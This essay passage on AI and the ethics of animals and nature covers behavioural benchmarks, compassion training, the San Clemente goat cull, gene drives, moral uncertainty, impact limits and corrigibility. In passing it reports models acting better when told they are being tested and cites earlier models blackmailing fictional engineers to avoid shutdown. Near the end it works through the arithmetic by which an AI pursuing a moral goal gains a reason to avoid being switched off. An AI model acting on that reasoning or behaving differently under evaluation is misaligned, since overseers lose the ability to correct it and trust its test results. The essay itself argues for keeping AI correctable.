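AnimalHarmBench (2025) uses a language model to grade other models' answers to questions involving harm to animals. ANIMA, a later test, grades models' moral reasoning, and MANTA raises animal issues indirectly and then presents the model with three rounds of counterarguments. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests measure what models write rather than what they do.

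Their own test has the model act as a travel agent that can search for and buy tickets. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where two of the seven options are a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. Ten models each made 156 bookings across 13 such destinations. An agent choosing at random would avoid exploiting animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%.

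The comparison with chance makes the models look more callous than the evidence warrants. The researchers wrote the harmful option to match the request best, so an agent that considered only the customer's request would choose it more often than chance. Nobody has yet measured what human travel agents would book in the same cases.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers changed the system prompt so that the agent worked for a company that favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently identify many of the harmful trips, but often ignored the harm unless the operator had shown concern about it. Their ability to recognise harm may also depend on how much publicity it has received. Under the original prompt, models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83%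 of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will give up fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it and lose no fuel, or swerve and usually lose two units. Each tractor had enough fuel to swerve every time and still finish the harvest. Hitting a rock used up ten units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the controls.

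In one version, the instructions said that the crew would be scored on its morality, but they didn't define morality or mention animals. The other version left this out. The table shows how often five of the models drove over the animal.

| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
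| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a moral agent would spend two units of fuel to avoid hurting a pig, but without it, the model called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". The pigs were not real, and some models described the task as a game, even though the instructions told them to act as though the consequences were real. These rates therefore don't predict what a model would do on a farm.

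Moral instructions were also fragile. When the researchers stopped Haiku from reasoning before each answer, its rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%. Adding four bullet points about driving the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised the rate from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. A working agent's prompt would normally contain many more operating instructions.

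All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Jotautaitė and colleagues found the reverse when models wrote about killing, though the non-farmed animals in that study were mostly pets. The models may have treated farm animals as the farmer's property, or wild ones as pests. The moral instruction didn't reduce theft of the neighbour's corn. It apparently worked when the game presented a choice about a particular animal, but it didn't make the models behave better in general.

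Anima International's essay describes a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Most current models call animal welfare important when asked. They differ more in whether they notice it unprompted, and most of all in whether they stand by it when it conflicts with something else or the user objects. In the tractor game, Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 39% when it used eight. Results can also differ between tests of behaviour. Of four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst in the tractor game.

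### Three thousand compassionate documents

A system prompt is easy to change, so researchers have tried to train concern for animals into the model itself. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained two versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one on about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports, in which considering animals' welfare led to good results, and the other on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The version trained on documents scored 77% on ANIMA, and the version trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

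Most of this advantage soon disappeared. After ordinary training on 2,500 examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is no real difference. AI companies train their models on far more than 5,000 unrelated examples, though they could also use far more than 3,000 documents.

The comparison was also uneven, because the version trained on documents received about 27 times as much relevant text. ANIMA also partly measures skill at answering questions. Ordinary training with no special material on animals raised an untrained model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

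More encouragingly, the model that read the documents also gave more compassionate answers about people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though its documents didn't mention humans. This difference remained after further training, although the test had only 15 questions. The training had no significant effect on measures of power-seeking or willingness to accept correction.

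Results conflict on which kind of text works best. In *Bioalignment*, questions and answers shifted Llama 3B much more than plain documents did, the opposite of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that documents worked better when they said that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that wording can also shift a model's stance. Its test offers two answers that acknowledge the animal's interests in mostly the same words but reach different conclusions, so a model can't do well just by knowing the vocabulary of animal welfare.

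### From cage-free eggs to gene drives

Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent to buy cage-free eggs when the extra cost is reasonable. The agent may have learned to care about hens, or it may have learned only to buy certain eggs. The difference would matter if the same model later had to decide whether to use gene drives to end predation.

Anthropic has studied this kind of problem with other values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its results in separate audits. If concern for animals works the same way, a model may learn more from discussing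 why a hen's suffering matters than from thousands of examples of handling egg orders.

That would be an optimistic guess, because nearly everyone who writes about blackmail condemns it, while people disagree about hens and rarely consider springtails. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can carry over, but their direct training improved the test score without improving the audit results. That result is probably the better guide to what happens when nobody has found the right method.

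Training a model on documents before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their earlier documents differed.

In easy cases about nature, different values can lead to the same decision. A decision to spare a wetland could come from ecocentrism, respect for every living thing in it, concern for its frogs, or a wish for clean water. A model trained on a thousand such decisions might learn any of these motives, and the difference would show only in a harder case, such as whether to cull deer that are destroying a forest. Training on documents that explain the reason for each decision could help, but someone would first have to choose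 which reason to give.

These tests reveal bad dispositions better than they confirm good ones, especially for a superintelligence. Some models drove over a pig when swerving had no downside, so they clearly lack a reliable concern for animals. But even a model that always swerves might behave badly if it had more power. The testers wrote all the options, whereas a superintelligence could invent its own, including filling a planet with tiny, blissful minds.

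A superintelligence would probably also recognise a test. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 that its shift was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19% to 10%. When they said that its treatment of animals would affect the score, the share fell below 1%. The travel study found no sign in 3,120 transcripts that models suspected a test. However, it relied on one small model to check the transcripts, which would not show suspicions that a system did not state.

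A more informative experiment, which none of these studies has run, would train a model only on uncontroversial cases, such as egg purchases and wetlands. It would then put the model in charge of a simulated world where the model could breed new creatures, remove predators or replace a forest with something more efficient.

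## What happens when these theories conflict, and could they serve as limits?

Rolston supported shooting feral goats on San Clemente Island to save rare plants. People had brought goats and other grazing animals there in the 1800s. Bowler and Mautz, two biologists who had visited the island, wrote in a 1985 letter, *Feral Goats on San Clemente Island*, that the goats had reduced its higher ground to grassland. Six species found only on the island were officially endangered or threatened, and by 1984 only 38 adults remained of a sparrow subspecies that lives nowhere else.

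The US Navy, which trains on the island, began an intensive eradication programme in 1972. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Kills 461 Goats on San Clemente Island* reports three days of shooting in July 1986, after an animal protection group, the Fund for Animals, had already removed about 3,400 goats. *Ecology of Feral Goats Eradicated on San Clemente Island, California* (Keegan and colleagues, 1994) describes the "Judas goat" technique used to find the last goats, in which a goat with a radio collar joins the survivors and leads hunters to them. It helped to eliminate 263 goats by April 1991. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removing Five Species That Occur on San Clemente Island* (2023), four plants and the sparrow have since recovered enough to leave the endangered list. Estimates for 2013 to 2018 range from 4,194 to 7,656 adult sparrows.

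### What should an AI have told the Navy?

Suppose the Navy had asked an AI in 1972 whether to kill the goats. A sentientist AI would give the plants no weight of their own. It would need to know how good the goats' lives were, how much they would suffer when shot, and what would happen to the sparrows and other animals as the shrubs disappeared. Regan's theory of animal rights would forbid the shooting regardless. A utilitarian might prefer quick eradication to permanent control, because keeping a herd at 1,000 by shooting 300 a year would kill more goats in four years than shooting the whole herd at the start. But a utilitarian who thought the goats' lives were good would also count as a loss all the future goats that eradication would prevent.

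An AI that followed Taylor would count each goat the same as each plant. Goats eat a great many plants, which seems to be a reason to remove them. They were also turning shrubland into grassland, which might be a reason to keep them, because a hectare of grass may hold far more individual plants than a hectare of shrubs. Varner would probably favour keeping the goats too, because they have desires and plants don't.

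Ecocentrists give the clearest advice, which is to remove the goats. An AI that followed their view would have to estimate how close each native species was to extinction and whether it would recover once the goats were gone. Ecocentrists could disagree about when an introduced animal starts to belong. Rolston called such animals "introduced misfits", but the goats had lived on San Clemente for generations, and an ecocentrist who judges animals by their present role might accept a small herd if the native plants could survive alongside it.

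A follower of Floridi would ask what each side contains that exists nowhere else. Bowler and Mautz saw nothing unique about the goats, because the tropics and subtropics alone had an estimated 295 million. Genetic tests later found that descendants of the removed goats were a distinct breed, so an AI that relied on the biologists' judgement would have undervalued the goats. The AI would also have to decide whether seeds in a freezer and a few goats on a farm preserve enough.

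A human-centred AI would have to weigh the wishes of botanists, animal lovers, taxpayers and the Navy. If it added up preferences, a good publicity campaign could change its answer. Gabriel would look for a rule that the different groups could accept as fair. The actual outcome was a rough compromise in which the Fund for Animals moved some goats and the Navy shot others. In *California Conflicts*, Jamieson (2024) says the case first looks like a textbook conflict between sentientism and biocentrism but turns out to involve many other values.

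### A bad marriage

Callicott described the wider dispute in 1980 in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair*. Philosophers had been arguing about whether to extend moral standing from humans to animals that can suffer. Callicott added Leopold's followers as a third party, and thought the first two sides had more in common with each other because both start from individuals. Concern for individual animals can conflict with concern for an ecosystem. For example, letting dairy cows graze in a steep wood above a trout stream is kind to the cows but can ruin the wood and the stream. Trapping beavers to restore a clear stream harms intelligent animals for the sake of fish, insects and the birds that eat them.

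Sagoff (1984) argued in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce* that if suffering creates a duty to help, the duty should apply wherever help is possible, including in the wild, where most suffering happens. A mouse may have 1,000 young in her lifetime and a cod a million or more. In a stable population, only about one offspring per parent survives to replace it, and the rest starve, freeze, fall ill or get eaten.

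Sagoff then proposed, in the manner of Jonathan Swift, that society convert national parks into farms, put contraceptives in surplus grain, heat animals' dens and feed birds soya protein shaped like worms. He thought an environmentalist must read this as proof that animal liberation is absurd, while a utilitarian such as Singer must take it seriously. Switching from welfare to rights doesn't resolve the conflict, he added, because only individuals have rights, and a whale doesn't acquire new ones when its species becomes endangered.

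Several philosophers have tried to reconcile animal ethics with environmental ethics. Callicott regretted his polemical tone, and in a 1998 reply he recalled that ten years earlier he had urged the two camps to unite against a common enemy. Jamieson (1997), in *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic*, argued that someone who gives standing only to sentient beings can still value a forest for its own sake. Sebo (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, thinks people with different moral theories should at least agree to reduce the suffering that humans cause in the wild, where they can do so respectfully and effectively. Campbell (2018), in *Animal Welfare and Environmental Ethics*, finds no common measure between animal welfare and theories that value ecosystems as wholes, but he thinks animal welfare can be reconciled with environmental theories that place value mainly in individuals, such as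 Taylor's.

These agreements cover much of what people can do now. They would cover much less of what a superintelligence could do, because heating every den in Yellowstone might take it very little effort.

### Should anyone end predation?

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it, rather than the usual half. If 1% of a population carried two copies of a perfect drive that did them no harm, nine generations later it would be in more than 99% of the relevant gene copies. For wolves, that might take about 40 years.

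Some advocates for wild animals want to use genetic technology to reduce suffering. Johannsen (2020), in *Editing Nature*, defends using gene drives to modify wild populations for the animals' benefit. Bruers and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Without Suffering*, consider turning predators into herbivores through gene drives, other genetic editing or selective breeding. BLTC's *Towards a Post-Darwinian Biosphere* outlines a redesign of the whole living world to reduce suffering, but says nobody is likely to carry it out soon.

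The philosopher Jeff McMahan asks in *The Meat Eaters* (2010) whether people ought to end predation if they could do so with little sacrifice. He concedes that trying now would be unwise, because without predators, herbivores might multiply until they starved, which could be worse than a quick death. Delon and Purves (2018) similarly argue in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* that ecosystems are so complex that we have no reason to expect large interventions to reduce suffering overall.

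That objection is strong against a human project, but weaker against an AI that could predict the results and control the herbivores' birth rate. A utilitarian might then favour the drive, though ending predation by wolves and lions would not help the young cod. Regan wouldn't favour it, because a wolf isn't responsible for its actions and so violates nobody's rights. Everett, in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation*, also denies that concern for animals commits anyone to protecting the rabbit from the fox.

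Better predictions would not make the proposal more acceptable to ecocentrists. Callicott wanted people to protect lynxes and cougars as essential members of their communities, and a lynx that grazes would no longer have that role. Taylor's duty of non-interference also rules out the drive. An AI could know all the relevant facts here and still have to choose between reducing suffering and preserving wild ecosystems.

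### Averages and parliaments

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) calls this moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about what is right that could remain even if every factual question were answered. One proposed way to handle it is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The AI gives each theory a credence *p*, its estimate of the chance that the theory is true, and a score *W*(*a*) for how good each action *a* is according to that theory. It then picks the action with the highest total across the theories, Σ *p* × *W*(*a*).

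Suppose an AI can release the drive, give vaccines and contraceptives to some wild animals on land that people already manage, or leave nature alone.

| Theory and credence | Release the drive | Treat some animals | Leave nature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentientism, 20% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Ecocentrism, 40% | −100 | −5 | 0 |
| Human-centred, 40% | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 199,952 | 2,002 | 0 |

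The AI releases the drive, although it thinks there is an 80% chance that doing so is wrong. It would still release it if its credence in sentientism fell to one in a thousand. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory dominates a decision like this despite very low credence, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) addresses it as a problem for machines.

The sentientist scores are so high because they count each animal separately, while the ecocentrist scores use a scale someone chose for ecosystems. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that multiplying all of one theory's scores by a positive number leaves its preferences unchanged. The sentientist could equally have written 10, 0.1 and 0, and then the AI would treat some animals instead.

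A moral parliament avoids the question of scale. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a version in which an AI simulates a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates debate, bargain and vote, and the AI follows the result. In this example, a parliament of 100 has 20 sentientists and 40 delegates from each of the other two groups. Treating some animals beats releasing the drive by 80 votes to 20, and beats leaving nature alone by 60 to 40. These votes stay the same even if the sentientist scores are multiplied by a thousand.

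Sentientists can fairly object that their numbers are large because a great many animals may be suffering, and that a simple vote gives this no more weight than a mild preference. Bargaining helps a little, since delegates can give way on minor matters to win on the one they care about most. Another danger is that a theory with 51 seats wins every vote. The philosopher Toby Ord and others have suggested giving each faction a chance of winning in proportion to its seats. This encourages the majority to compromise, but it may sometimes let a small faction release the drive.

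Both methods need someone to choose the credences and list the options. Expected choiceworthiness also needs a complete set of scores, which a theory can't provide if its rankings are circular, as those of limited aggregation can be. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* says that a parliament doesn't guarantee a good result for people, because the utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity and people would depend on other delegates, such as the Kantians, to stop them.

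### Bans, penalties and quantilisers

Delegates who can't agree on what the world should become may find it easier to agree on what an AI must not do. Taylor's duties and Korecki's minimal rule already have this form. A ban on irreversible harm would be a natural addition, and it would stop the gene drive, which nobody could reliably recall from the wild.

The ban is harder to apply on San Clemente, because the extinction of a species and the death of a goat are both irreversible. If the ban protects individuals, the AI can't shoot any goats. If it protects only species, the AI can shoot every goat on the island, since there are plenty of goats elsewhere. And if it covers only harm that the AI causes itself, the AI can obey it by doing nothing while the goats eat the last of the plants.

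An impact penalty is more flexible. The AI picks the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λ*I*(*a*), where *U* measures success at its task, *I* measures how much the action changes the world, and λ is the weight given to impact. Suppose fencing off a few plants scores 5 for success and 1 for impact, and removing every goat scores 9 for success and 6 for impact. With λ at 0.5, the AI removes the goats, because that scores 6 and the fence scores 4.5. With λ at 1, it builds the fence, which now scores 4 to the removal's 3. With λ above 5, both actions score below zero, so the AI does nothing.

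The definition of *I* matters even more than λ. One approach penalises an AI for making states of the world unreachable. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), develops another, which penalises an AI for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The hope is that an AI that preserves many options will also preserve the ones people care about, even if nobody has listed them. But a measure of reachable states could treat goats as interchangeable. The state "a goat lives here" would still be reachable after the AI shoots a goat if someone could bring in another. Regan would object that this assumes individuals are replaceable.

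Impact also has to be measured against a baseline. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the AI has a reason to prevent all change, including evolution. If it is what would have happened without the AI, rescuing a doomed plant counts as a large impact, and the AI is penalized for it.

Mild optimisation instead addresses the AI's search for extreme plans. The best-known example is the quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Designers start with a base distribution, which gives a probability for each action in a set. The set might be the plans that experienced park rangers would propose. The AI ranks these plans by expected score. A maximiser would take the top plan, but a quantiliser picks at random from the best fraction *q*, in proportion to the original probabilities.

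If *q* is 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the rangers. Suppose one ranger in a million would propose poisoning the island's water, and this plan gets the highest score because it kills every goat. A maximiser is certain to choose it, while the quantiliser chooses it at most once in 10,000 times. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the rangers' own plans would cause, whichever kind of harm people later decide to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a big heap that contains one rotten apple.

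The guarantee weakens as the AI makes more choices. An AI that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of poisoning the water, would have a 63% chance of poisoning it at least once. Someone also has to choose *q*, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem how an agent could adjust a similar threshold itself. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trustworthy base distributions come from.

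A quantiliser protects against plans that people would hardly ever propose, such as filling a planet with tiny minds, but not against plans that people propose all the time. If an AI learned its base distribution from poultry farmers, it would choose one of their more profitable plans, and most of those would involve keeping birds in crowded sheds. This is especially awkward for the four theories. Biocentrists, ecocentrists and sentientists all think that some ordinary human behaviour is badly wrong, and a quantiliser would take that behaviour as its starting point.

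### What limits leave unsolved

Of the four failure patterns, limits do most to prevent mass production and replacement. A rule against killing sentient beings gives an AI no moral reason to breed happier ones, though its ordinary task could still give it a reason to breed them. For example, if a company told an AI to sell as much honey as possible, the AI might breed enormous numbers of bees without breaking that rule.

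Neglect remains a problem when these theories serve as limits, because the AI will still sacrifice whatever the limits leave out if that helps with its task. Errors of scale do less damage in a limit than in a goal, since a threshold ten times too strict makes the AI useless and one ten times too loose lets through some harm. A sign error in an impact penalty would be much worse, because it would reward the AI for changing the world as much as possible.

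Adding limits from several theories closes some gaps but also leaves the AI fewer permissible plans. If five theories each ruled out half of all plans, independently of the others, about 3% of plans would satisfy all five. If each ruled out 90%, one plan in 100,000 would.

A strict biocentric limit would rule out even a fence to protect the rare plants, because digging the post holes kills soil bacteria. If an AI runs a dam and must either dry out a wetland or flood a town, doing nothing also leads to one of those harms. A limit that counts inaction as harm would then forbid every choice.

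Designers could tell such an AI to choose whatever does the least harm. It would then be minimising a total again, and would need to know how many harmed reeds are as bad as one flooded kitchen. Exempting small harms, as designers might do for Taylor's principles, would help here too. But an AI that makes millions of decisions may do a lot of damage through harms that are each small enough to be exempt.

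### Letting the rain fall

In *On green*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) doubts that respect for nature comes down to weighing harms. He borrows colours from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which blue stands for knowledge, black for power, white for morality and green for nature. His model of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* who lets the rain fall when other wizards would use magic to keep it off.

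Carlsmith accepts the common explanation for this restraint, that the world is complicated and meddling tends to go wrong, but thinks there is more to it. Casually cutting down a giant redwood for timber seems wrong to him, though he isn't thinking of the tree's usefulness and doesn't suppose it is conscious. He suggests that people may need this kind of respect more as they gain knowledge and power. If he is right, a superintelligence could understand a forest completely and still have a reason to leave it standing, which Floridi's caution could not provide.

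Carlsmith sees research on low-impact agents and mild optimisation as an attempt to put something like green into a machine. Yudkowsky has largely given up on this because he thinks such restraint doesn't come naturally to agents smart enough to do difficult things. Carlsmith wonders whether the idea is really incoherent or whether people with a certain kind of philosophy can't recognise it.

He has serious doubts of his own. The feeling is stronger for trees that are big, old and impressive, and it might not hold up under careful thought. Green can also excuse passivity. People have used it to argue for accepting death and the suffering of wild animals, and he isn't sure it can explain why curing cancer is all right. Nor can people learn what to do just by looking to nature, since a chainsaw is as much a part of the real world as a redwood. His best guess is that much of the value of the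 future lies in radical changes, and that the wrong sort of green could lead people catastrophically astray.

San Clemente shows that restraint alone does little to resolve these conflicts. If the Navy had left the goats alone, they would have destroyed the plants, and saving the plants took almost twenty years of hunting. Carlsmith suggests a garden as an alternative to total control, because a gardener weeds and plants but also lets things grow. But a gardener still has to choose what to remove, and the Fund for Animals would have objected to killing the goats even if the Navy had called it gardening.

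### Who can press stop?

Any of these limits may be mistaken, so people need to be able to stop an AI, inspect it and change its aims. AI researchers call a system that accepts such correction "corrigible". Correction works well together with a ban on irreversible harm, because people can't undo some mistakes, such as a gene drive that has already spread.

Someone who cares about more than humans has good reasons to want an AI that people can correct. Callicott changed his mind about the land ethic, and Rethink Priorities' estimates for shrimps have changed a lot. An AI that had locked in either earlier version could have done great harm by acting on it. Keeping the AI correctable also gives supporters of every theory a chance to persuade people later.

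But an AI that pursued one of these theories as a goal would accept correction only while it expected correction to help. Suppose it has a plan to end chicken farming, with a 90% chance of producing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 500 units of harm. Acting without oversight has an expected value of 90 − 50, or 40. If people always stop the plan when it would do harm, and mistakenly stop it 20% of the time when it would do good, oversight raises the expected value to 72. But if they want cheap chicken and so stop a good plan 70% of the time, the expected value with oversight is only 27. That is less than 40, so the AI has a reason to avoid being switched off.

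The AI could be right about the chickens and still be dangerous, because an AI that gave insects the wrong moral weight would reason in the same way. Designers would therefore have to make accepting correction a separate limit that holds even when the AI's moral theory implies that it should resist. This limit would have a real drawback for sentientists, because the AI would have to let people use their control to keep factory farms open.

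Human correction also lets humans make the final decision about beings that can't object. Developers could let animal welfare groups and conservation agencies call for a review too, so that someone speaks for animals and plants. But these groups could ask for opposite corrections, as the Fund for Animals and the Fish and Wildlife Service would have done on San Clemente.
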